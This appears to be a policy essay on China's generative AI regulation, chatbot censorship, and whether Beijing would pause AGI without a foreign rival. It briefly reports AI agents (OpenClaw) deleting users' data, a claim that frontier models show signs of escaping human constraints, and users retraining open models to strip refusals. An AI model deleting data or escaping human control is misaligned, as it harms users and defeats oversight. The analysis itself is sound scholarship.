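The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) accepted 64 generative AI services in 2023 and 238 in 2024. It accepted another 446 in 2025, bringing the total to 748, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). By 31 October 2026 the total was 1,245, according to the CAC's *Announcement on Filed Generative AI Services* (2026). The average pace rose from about 37 services a month in 2025 to about 50 a month in the first ten months of 2026.

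A company that builds an app on a filed model can use a simpler procedure and register with the local office of the CAC. By the same date, companies had registered 955 apps this way. The 2024 document requires a company that builds on someone else's model to use a filed one, which in practice excludes American models.

Local governments compete to make filing easy. Officials in Beijing offer companies individual guidance and have cut the average filing time to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). By February 2026, companies there had filed 216 models, more than in any other city.

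The government approves a great many chatbots, but the CAC doesn't publish how many applications it rejects or how many companies give up. The increase may have come from regulators becoming more relaxed or, as Singer and Sheehan suggest, more confident that companies can control what their models write.

Singer and Sheehan add that officials may have come to see chatbots as less dangerous than social media. A chatbot's forbidden answer about Taiwan reaches one user, while a blogger's post may reach a million people, who may also learn that others have read it. A chatbot's answer can still go viral if a user posts a screenshot, but the screenshot is then subject to the usual social media censorship.

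### Models that leave the company's computers

A company has less control over a model that runs on a customer's phone than over a chatbot that runs on its own computers, where it can monitor it. In some ways, a model on a phone is like the typewriters that worried Ceaușescu. China's 2025 standard requires phone makers to install a security module that checks the model's output against a keyword list and keeps a log. The phone updates the list when it goes online, and the module must allow the log to be uploaded or exported. The CAC accepted seven of these phone services in one batch in July 2026 and three more that autumn.

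The bigger gap in the system is open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. DeepSeek and Alibaba publish their best-known models this way. The July 2023 rules cover services to the public rather than files on a private computer. A user with a powerful machine and some skill can try to retrain a model to answer forbidden questions. Some foreign companies have tried this with DeepSeek's models, not always successfully, according to research cited in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* (Wang, 2026).

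The government has tolerated this gap, presumably because open models bring Chinese companies users around the world and very few people in China will make the effort to exploit it. Roberts's work on friction suggests that tolerating it carries little risk for the government.

### What the chatbots refuse

Chinese models refuse to answer questions about Chinese politics far more often than American models do. The best measurement comes from *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), in which Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 such questions to four Chinese and five American models. DeepSeek refused 36% of the questions and Ernie Bot 32%, while OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama models refused fewer than 3%.

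When the Chinese models did answer, they tended to give shorter answers, and some made more mistakes. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were inaccurate, compared with no more than about 10% for any American model.

A model might avoid a subject only because censors had removed it from the Chinese web pages the model was trained on. Pan and Xu tested this by asking models the same questions in Chinese and English. The models refused to answer more often in Chinese, but the difference between languages was smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. Censored training data therefore can't easily explain the whole difference between the two countries' models, and companies have probably also trained their models to refuse.

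The refusal rate depends heavily on the questions. In January 2025 Promptfoo, an American company that tests AI software, gave DeepSeek-R1 1,360 prompts on subjects it expected to be sensitive. For about 85% of them, the model either refused or answered with official slogans. The national standard's 5% limit on refusals applies to questions that the company itself has chosen as answerable, so a 36% refusal rate on other questions does not necessarily violate it.

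Outright refusals are also easier to notice than slanted answers. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading party narratives as American models. The centre has an obvious interest in that result, but the result is consistent with the independent studies. Wang cites three European assessments that found distorted answers about Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Wang also cites a report that a Ugandan chatbot based on an Alibaba model softened criticism of Uganda's government as well as China's.

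None of these studies measured what Chinese users believe after talking to a chatbot. If most users have little interest in forbidden subjects, like the Beijing students who ignored their free VPNs, a bland answer may satisfy them.

Political controls do not seem to have slowed China's technical progress in AI much. DeepSeek released R1, which came close to the best American models, in January 2025, after almost a year and a half under the July 2023 rules. Developers can train a model to avoid discussing Tiananmen and still have it write excellent software. On this evidence, censoring chatbots hardly involves a dictator's dilemma, because the economic loss is small.

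### Confidence and control

In July 2025, Singer and Sheehan argued that China's leaders tighten control over AI when they feel technologically strong and loosen it when they feel behind. A strong economy also encourages tighter control and a weak one looser control, because a government can more easily restrict companies during a boom. Singer and Sheehan divide the years since 2017 into four periods.

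| Period | View of Chinese AI | Economy | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up | Growth of about 6.5% a year | Heavy investment, few rules |
| 2020 to late 2022 | Strong, especially in facial recognition | Growth of 8.4% in 2021, after the pandemic slump | Crackdown on technology companies, first algorithm rules |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind, after ChatGPT | Growth of about 3% in 2022, a property crisis | Softer rules, faster approvals |
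| From early 2025 | Strong, after DeepSeek | Weak | Mixed |

In the second period, regulators halted the financial company Ant's public share sale days before it was due and fined its affiliate Alibaba $2.8 billion. In the third, the planning ministry, whose main concern is growth, gained influence over AI policy. Its name comes second on the July 2023 rules, after the CAC's. The government also put off plans for a general AI law.

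If the theory is right, foreign rivalry both encourages China to adopt AI and affects how tightly the party controls it at home. The evidence is thin, though, because the theory rests on only three policy changes, and several possible causes coincided in the most important one. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China. ChatGPT appeared on 30 November, days after protests against pandemic lockdowns had spread across China. The economy was in its worst year for decades apart from 2020, and by June 2023 youth unemployment was above 20%.

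Wanting to catch up with the United States would have been reason enough for China to relax its AI rules in 2023, and concern about angry, unemployed graduates might have been too. The Chinese legal scholar Zhang Linghan titled an analysis of the July rules "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security", which fits either motive.

The order of events suggests that these pressures did not directly lead regulators to loosen the rules, since all of them were already present when the CAC published its strict draft in April 2023. The CAC softened the draft only after companies and scholars had explained its drawbacks. Rivalry may have made officials more willing to listen, but the direct pressure came from domestic industry.

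The years before 2020 may better separate the effects of technological confidence and the economy. Growth was 6.5% and the economy was not in crisis, yet the government imposed few rules on AI while it thought China was behind. This suggests that technological confidence matters more. But the technology was also new, and few governments had written AI rules by then.

A simpler explanation is that the CAC regulates technologies once large numbers of people have started to use them. It wrote rules for recommendation algorithms when hundreds of millions of people were getting their news from them, and for chatbots once the public wanted them. This would produce much the same pattern even if the leaders' confidence had not changed.

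Confidence is also hard to measure, like entrenchment in Acemoglu and Robinson's model. Singer and Sheehan infer it partly from China's market share and research output, which is reasonable, but neither shows what Xi Jinping thought.

### After July 2025

According to Singer and Sheehan, DeepSeek's success made China's AI companies look strong while its economy remained weak. It was the first time since 2017 that these two influences on policy had diverged, so later policy might show which matters more.

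The government has introduced several new controls. Since September 2025, companies have had to label AI-generated content, both visibly and in the file's metadata. In February 2026, the CAC began a crackdown on false content spread without a label, according to a monthly digest by the law firm Merits & Tree (2026). In April, five agencies published rules on chatbots that imitate human personalities, such as virtual companions. Their makers must manage safety from launch to shutdown and may not give users' conversations to third parties, according to GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office and four other departments* (2026). The rules took effect in July.

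Enforcement has grown too. In the first phase of a 2025 campaign against misuse of AI, the CAC took action against about 3,500 AI products and removed 960,000 pieces of content. Merits & Tree report that in the first phase of a similar campaign in 2026, the CAC dealt with more than 14,000 products and over 6 million pieces of content. The number of generative AI users rose by only about a third between June 2025 and June 2026, from 515 million to more than 700 million, so growth in users alone can't explain the increase in enforcement. But the number of AI products may have grown much faster, and the CAC may have counted differently in the two campaigns.

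The government promoted AI just as energetically. In August 2025 the State Council issued detailed goals for its "AI Plus" programme to spread AI through the economy. It set adoption targets for smart devices and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Provinces from Heilongjiang to Hainan have since written their own plans, and in July 2026 Wuhan proposed measures to support companies that make agents.

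The number of new rules is a poor measure of how strict the government has become. According to China Daily's *AI focus shifts to application and regulation* (2026), an official at the China Internet Network Information Center said that the authorities had written around 20 AI regulations since June 2025. The same official also described guidelines from the education, commerce and health authorities on bringing AI into their fields.

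Some measures both promote AI and address its risks. In October 2025 the legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law to include AI for the first time, effective January 2026. The new clause, which Merits & Tree describe as promoting both AI safety and AI development, commits the state to support research, training data and computing power and to monitor risks. In July 2026 the planning ministry said it would speed up the general AI law, which the government had put off during the years of looser regulation after ChatGPT. Because the ministry's job is to promote growth, it is unlikely to want a law that cripples the industry.

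The economy was still sluggish in late 2026. It grew by 4.5% in the third quarter, according to China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026), which also reports that regulators stepped up enforcement during the year. Enforcement should have eased if economic weakness alone determined policy. Confidence alone might have produced something closer to the crackdown of 2020 to 2022, when the government was willing to wipe out tens of billions of dollars in company value, far more than labels and safeguards for lonely users cost AI companies. The record fits a mixture of the two influences, but it isn't much of a test because Singer and Sheehan did not predict how they would combine.

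Their examples of renewed control also combine measures with different motives. After R1's release, officials in DeepSeek's home province reportedly screened investors before they could meet its managers, and some employees reportedly had to hand in their passports because they might know state secrets. These restrictions protect Chinese technology from foreigners and would make little sense for a country without rivals. The labelling rules and political tests deal with what people inside China read and post, and the party would have reason to want them even if no other country were developing AI.

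## Would Beijing stop frontier AI if it had no rival?

Chinese law limits what chatbots may write for the public but lets laboratories build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. Nobody knows whether the Chinese Communist Party would still allow this without a foreign rival, because it has always had one. The best evidence is what its leaders have said about losing control of AI, who they said it to, and what they ordered at the same time.

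### Elon Musk's warning

Tegmark's case that the party might want to stop rests partly on a story about Elon Musk. In a CNBC report that Newsio (2024) republished, he said Musk had told him about a "high level meeting" with Chinese officials in early 2023. Musk had warned them that if anyone built AGI, a superintelligence (an AI system far more capable than any person), rather than the party, would control China. According to Tegmark, the officials reacted strongly, and some "really hadn't thought about that". Less than a month later, he said, China brought out its first AI regulations.

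The dates don't support the idea that Musk's warning led China to regulate AI. Musk was in Beijing on 30 May 2023, and in an online talk on 12 July he said he had given the warning on that trip, according to Business Insider's *Elon Musk says he told China's leaders that if a 'digital superintelligence'* (2023). The government issued its rules for generative AI the day after the talk, as TechCentral reported, but it had published the draft in April, before he arrived. Officials in Beijing told him that they were already planning AI rules, according to VOA's *Musk Says China Detailed Plans to Regulate AI* (2023). China's rules on recommendation algorithms had been in force since March 2022.

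Musk may have had an earlier, unreported meeting, but his own account points to May. His warning also had no visible effect on the July rules, which were looser than the April draft.

The officials' surprise is easier to believe, though the story is second-hand. If they were surprised, they had missed a discussion in their own country. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) describes a 2021 paper co-written by Wen Gao, the director of a major Chinese AI laboratory, who has led a Politburo study session on AI. Gao and his co-authors argued that an AGI might improve itself until it far surpassed people, and that without countermeasures the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic".

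### What Chinese leaders have said about control

Official Chinese statements about controlling AI are hard to interpret because their key terms have more than one meaning. *Anquan* can mean safety or security. DigiChina's *Forum* on a speech by Xi Jinping points out that when officials call for "controllable" AI, they may mean AI that obeys the party, resists hackers or uses Chinese chips. The table lists the main statements that might refer to AI escaping human control.

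| Date | Speaker and audience | Message |
|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | Science ministry's expert committee, to Chinese developers | AI should always be under human control |
| October 2023 | Xi, to foreign governments | AI should always remain under human control |
| July 2024 | Party leadership, in a five-yearly policy document | China needs oversight systems for AI safety |
| 20 January 2026 | Xi, to ministers and provincial leaders | AI brings opportunities and hidden dangers |
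| 30 January 2026 | Xi, to the Politburo | Officials should prepare for technology getting out of control |
| 17 July 2026 | Xi, to an international conference in Shanghai | Governments should "forestall loss of control" |
| 16 November 2026 | A writer in *Qiushi*, to party members | AI could threaten human survival |

The 2024 document placed AI safety after food and drug safety and near disaster prevention, and dealt with chatbot content elsewhere. Sheehan reasonably concludes that the leaders had large accidents in mind. The Politburo also held a study session in April 2025 on strengthening AI development and regulation, according to CCTV+'s *Xi Outlines Main Directions for Developing New Quality Productive Forces* (2026), a state media release.

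The Economist's *Why China's government worries about AI* (2026) reported that in a speech early that year Xi had raised a potential loss of control over frontier AI, "perhaps for the first time". This was probably his speech to the Politburo on 30 January, which was about future industries. Near the end he told officials to prepare for new risks, such as technology getting out of control, ethical lapses and the misuse of data. The industries he named were quantum technology, biomanufacturing, hydrogen and fusion power, brain-computer interfaces, robots and 6G networks, so the warning covered much more than AI. He didn't mention loss of control in the published text of his 20 January speech.

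According to DigiChina, Xi's first known warning specifically about losing control of AI came in July 2026. DigiChina adds that his speech left unclear whether China's leaders worry about systems pursuing goals their makers never intended.

The November article in *Qiushi*, published under the name Qing Yuan, is much clearer on this point. It states that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. But the warning takes up only a sentence or two of a long article that also covers deepfakes, attacks on power grids, poor countries' lack of computing power and other countries' export controls. *Qiushi* is also a theory journal, and can publish arguments that the leadership has not adopted as policy.

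### Words for foreigners and orders at home

Xi has reasons to talk about human control abroad whether or not he fears AI, because a government that wants to help write the world's AI rules has to sound responsible. In his Shanghai speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) also presented a new China-based organization for international AI cooperation, offered developing countries 5,000 training places, and criticized states that put their own security above that of others. He called AI a "new engine of world economic growth" and compared it to a fine horse that should gallop with both speed and stability.

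His January remark to the Politburo is better evidence of worry because he was talking to colleagues, although the party later published the text. But the remark was one clause in the last of five points. In the others, he called for more public money, patience with failure, and exceptional measures to master technologies that foreigners could withhold. Officials who followed these instructions would build faster and watch for accidents.

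In May 2024 China set up a 344 billion yuan fund for its chip industry, and in January 2025 it set up one of about 60 billion yuan for AI. The chip fund is largely a response to American export controls, so it is weak evidence of what China would do without a rival. The AI fund would make sense with or without a rival.

When Chinese regulators have slowed an AI product, they have restricted its use but not its development. In March 2026 hundreds of people queued outside Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen to install OpenClaw, an AI agent that Tencent and other big companies were promoting. OpenClaw soon had more users in China than in any other country. Then agents deleted some people's data, and officials worried that hackers could take over users' devices. Regulators banned the software from banks and other sensitive sectors, and the government later asked experts to propose safety standards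 for agents. It did this while competing hard with the United States, so domestic worries can evidently outweigh rivalry when the restrictions affect only one product.

### The talks of 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling for a slowdown in frontier AI. He also wanted tighter limits on chip sales to China, to preserve the American lead that would make slowing down possible. China's foreign ministry called the essay "fearmongering". Qi (2026) interviewed experts for *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, an article in the state newspaper *Global Times*. They claimed that Americans on both sides of the slowdown debate wanted to contain China.

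Official Chinese criticism of Amodei is poor evidence of what Beijing thinks about slowing AI development. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026) found that official critics mostly attacked the way he wrote about China and barely discussed the pace of development. Chinese technology and policy experts were more often sceptical than hostile, doubting Amodei's motives or whether a slowdown could work. Some influential policy advisers privately expressed interest in a slowdown.

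Xi visited the White House on 24 September and said that people had the capability and responsibility to keep AI "always under human control" (The Business Times, *'Under human control'*, 2026). Donald Trump had written beforehand that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and that China agreed. The governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, but neither agreed to slow anything down (Lee, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, 2026). In China's account of the talks, Xi proposed jointly preventing the "misuse and abuse" of AI (Stan, *'Always under human control'*, 2026). That phrase suggests harm by people using AI more than AI escaping human control.

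The two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Afterwards, Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without explaining them. His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China's short official record repeated the phrase about human control but added little else.

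In public, Xi was more willing than Trump to talk about limits on AI. He may be more worried, but a country that is behind also has good reason to favour limits on the one ahead. Both countries kept building AI, as Tegmark and his opponents would expect of governments that have rivals.

### Does Beijing want AGI?

People who study Chinese AI disagree about whether the government is trying to build AGI or mainly wants ordinary AI in every factory and hospital. Thompson (2026) recalls in *How China Thinks About AI* that several experts long insisted China was not "AGI-pilled", slang for being convinced that AGI is coming and will matter enormously. The adoption targets in the government's "AI Plus" programme support their view. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* likewise describes Chinese developers competing along different lines from American ones, because of the constraints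 on their industry and the government's priorities.

Chinese laboratories now sound more ambitious than that. Zhipu, a leading AI company, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", jacquesthibs reports, and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called self-improving AI "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs's impression is that Chinese companies increasingly believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. If party leaders think the same way, they may picture AGI as a large, obedient workforce that would bring huge economic gains and be unlikely to escape their control.

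The emphasis on industrial use is also weak evidence of what the party would prefer. American export controls have left Chinese companies short of advanced chips, which gives them reason to make cheap, efficient models even if their owners and the government care only about AGI. Without a rival, China would not face these controls, so it might have more computing power for AGI as well as less reason to hurry.

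The dispute matters for Tegmark's argument because AI for wide industrial use resembles what he calls tool AI. If that is all the party wants, it would lose little by giving up AGI. But it would still have to set a limit on how capable and general AI can become, and enforce it. Companies selling agents to factories will keep making them more capable and more general, so a government that never decided to build AGI might get it anyway.

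### Jobs and unrest

The party worries about AI causing unemployment, a concern largely separate from the fear that AI could escape human control. The share of Chinese workers who fear that AI might replace them rose from 49% in 2024 to 59% in 2025, according to a state think-tank report cited by The Economist. Youth unemployment was about 16% in early 2026. In *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, Sheehan thinks that, as far as outsiders can tell, senior officials now share this fear, and that the party also worries about the public's anxiety itself.

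These worries are already practical in Wuhan, where taxi drivers petitioned the government to slow the expansion of driverless taxis. In late March 2026 more than a hundred of the driverless taxis stopped suddenly, stranding passengers on highways for up to two hours, and officials from the police ministry and elsewhere met to discuss such incidents. In December 2025 Beijing's government published a ruling that companies could not dismiss workers on the grounds that AI had replaced them.

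A rule against such dismissals slows the use of AI, since a company saves less by buying software if it must keep paying the workers the software replaces. The rule does not limit how capable the software may become. Fear of unemployment therefore gives the party a reason to control the pace of adoption, which it can do without closing laboratories. Singer suggests in *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire* that China might be the first country to face these labour-market problems because it is spreading AI so quickly. If so, the party's tolerance for unemployment will become clearer in the next few years.

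### What might change without a rival

Without foreign rivals, the party's thinking would change most on loss of control. A government adviser in Beijing told The Economist that winning the AI race was "life or death" for the party, and that if forced to choose it would put its technological goals above everything else. Those goals also include growth, but talk of a race implies a competitor. Without one, the party would give up little by taking the warnings in *Qiushi* seriously.

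Without a rival, Beijing could also be tougher on AI companies. The party depends on private firms for a technology that may one day decide national power, but it relies on trusted academics for advice on regulating them because the firms' interests may differ from its own. It was willing to humble Alibaba over a financial business that was far less of a threat than an AGI, which might let its owner govern China. If it had no rival, the party could break up a company that owned an AGI without worrying that the United States would pull ahead.

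However, the party has domestic reasons to want advanced AI even without foreign rivals. When Xi spoke to senior officials on 20 January 2026, he gave AI as his first example of the changes shaping China's prospects, and a shrinking, ageing population as his second. Machines that can do more of the work would help fewer workers support more pensioners. The party also relies on economic growth for public support and benefits from surveillance, and AI could help with both.

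None of this strictly requires AGI, so if the party believed Tegmark, it would make do with tool AI. But it might not believe him. It has kept control of newspapers, television, the internet and chatbots, often after foreigners predicted that it couldn't, so its leaders are likely to think they can manage the next technology too. Xi describes AI as a "trusted tool", and Qing Yuan recommends using AI to help regulators keep up.

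Without a foreign rival, the party might also hear fewer warnings about AI. Sheehan writes that Chinese discussion of AI safety grew quickly after the American release of ChatGPT, that several leading Chinese scientists issued warnings jointly with foreign colleagues, and that Chinese safety research often builds on work from Western universities. If no foreign laboratories were working at the frontier, Chinese officials would learn about dangerous behaviour only from their own systems and from engineers who might be afraid to report it.

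Without a rival, the party would probably restrict AI more than it does now and develop it more slowly, but there is little evidence that it would give up on the technology. Party officials have so far responded to each danger with standards, monitoring and limits on use.

### Slower development in state hands

A ruler without rivals can postpone AGI without renouncing it, and a simple example with invented figures shows when waiting is the better choice. Suppose the ruler earns 100 a year and AGI would raise this to 120 permanently. If engineers build it now, there is a 10% chance that the ruler loses control and gets nothing from then on. If they spend ten years on safety research first, the chance falls to 2%. The table gives the total value of each choice to a patient ruler, who values next year's income at 95% of this year's, and to an impatient one, who values it at 90%.

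| Choice | Patient ruler | Impatient ruler |
|---|---|---|
| Never build AGI | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Build it now | 2,160 | 1,080 |
| Build it after ten years | 2,211 | 1,061 |

Without a rival, whether a ruler builds frontier AI immediately or waits depends on his patience. Even a patient ruler might not dare to wait if a rival might build it first. Xi turned 73 in 2026, so he may be less patient than his party.

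This result only partly supports Tegmark, because the patient ruler in the example accepts a 2% chance of disaster, whereas Tegmark's ruler would wait for a guarantee of safety. The example also assumes that ten years of research would make AGI safer. If researchers can learn to control advanced systems only by building them, a long pause might reduce the risk much less.

State ownership would make a slow schedule easier to enforce. In his January speech to the Politburo, Xi called the large companies owned by the central government the "national team" of innovation and said they should become a main force in future industries. But he also said many such industries begin with breakthroughs by individual companies, and he asked for more support for private start-ups, so he was not proposing a state monopoly.

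A party without rivals might go further and allow only one or two government laboratories to work on frontier models. No entrepreneur could then become too powerful, and no laboratory would cut corners to beat a competitor. But the managers of those laboratories would become the insiders who could threaten the party. The policy would also exclude private laboratories such as DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund, and progress would probably slow more than the party intended, as it did with Soviet computers.

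### The Gulf monarchies

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are autocracies with no realistic chance of winning the race for AGI, yet both are investing heavily in AI. The Emirates appointed a minister for AI in 2017, and a government research institute in Abu Dhabi has released language models called Falcon since 2023. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, has bought a stake in OpenAI. In May 2025 the Emirates and the United States announced plans for a cluster of data centres in Abu Dhabi that would eventually use 5 gigawatts of power, about as much as five large nuclear reactors produce. That month Saudi Arabia's crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, launched Humain, an AI company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund.

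Income is probably the main motive. Oil provided around 60% of the Saudi government's revenue in 2024, and both countries have the cheap energy and spare capital that data centres need. Shares in foreign AI companies and rent from data centres can earn money whichever country leads in AI.

Security also matters to both monarchies, mainly because AI can help them keep American protection. Iran and its allies have threatened them for years, and the Houthis, a Yemeni movement that Iran supports, attacked Abu Dhabi with drones and missiles in January 2022. Neither monarchy needs a frontier model to keep up with Iran, but hosting American chips gives the United States another reason to defend the two countries. The Emirati company G42 moved away from Chinese equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024, so it was willing to side with the United States to get American technology.

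Prestige better explains the Falcon models, since the institute gave most of them away and stronger ones were available from American and Chinese companies. The two monarchies also compete with each other to be the region's technology centre.

The rulers of the UAE and Saudi Arabia have less to fear from AI at home than the CCP does. Emirati citizens make up only about a tenth of the UAE's population, and many of them work for the state. If software replaces foreign workers, the government can let their visas expire. The ruling families also oversee the new AI companies. The Emirati president's brother, who is also his national security adviser, chairs G42, and Saudi Arabia's crown prince chairs Humain.

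The Gulf states show that autocrats outside the race between America and China still want AI, but they are a poor guide to whether a ruler without rivals would build AGI. If the Emirates refused to invest, they would lose the income and barely reduce the danger of an uncontrollable system, because American and Chinese laboratories would carry on. A Chinese government with no rivals, however, would decide whether anybody built AGI, so its refusal would remove most of the danger.
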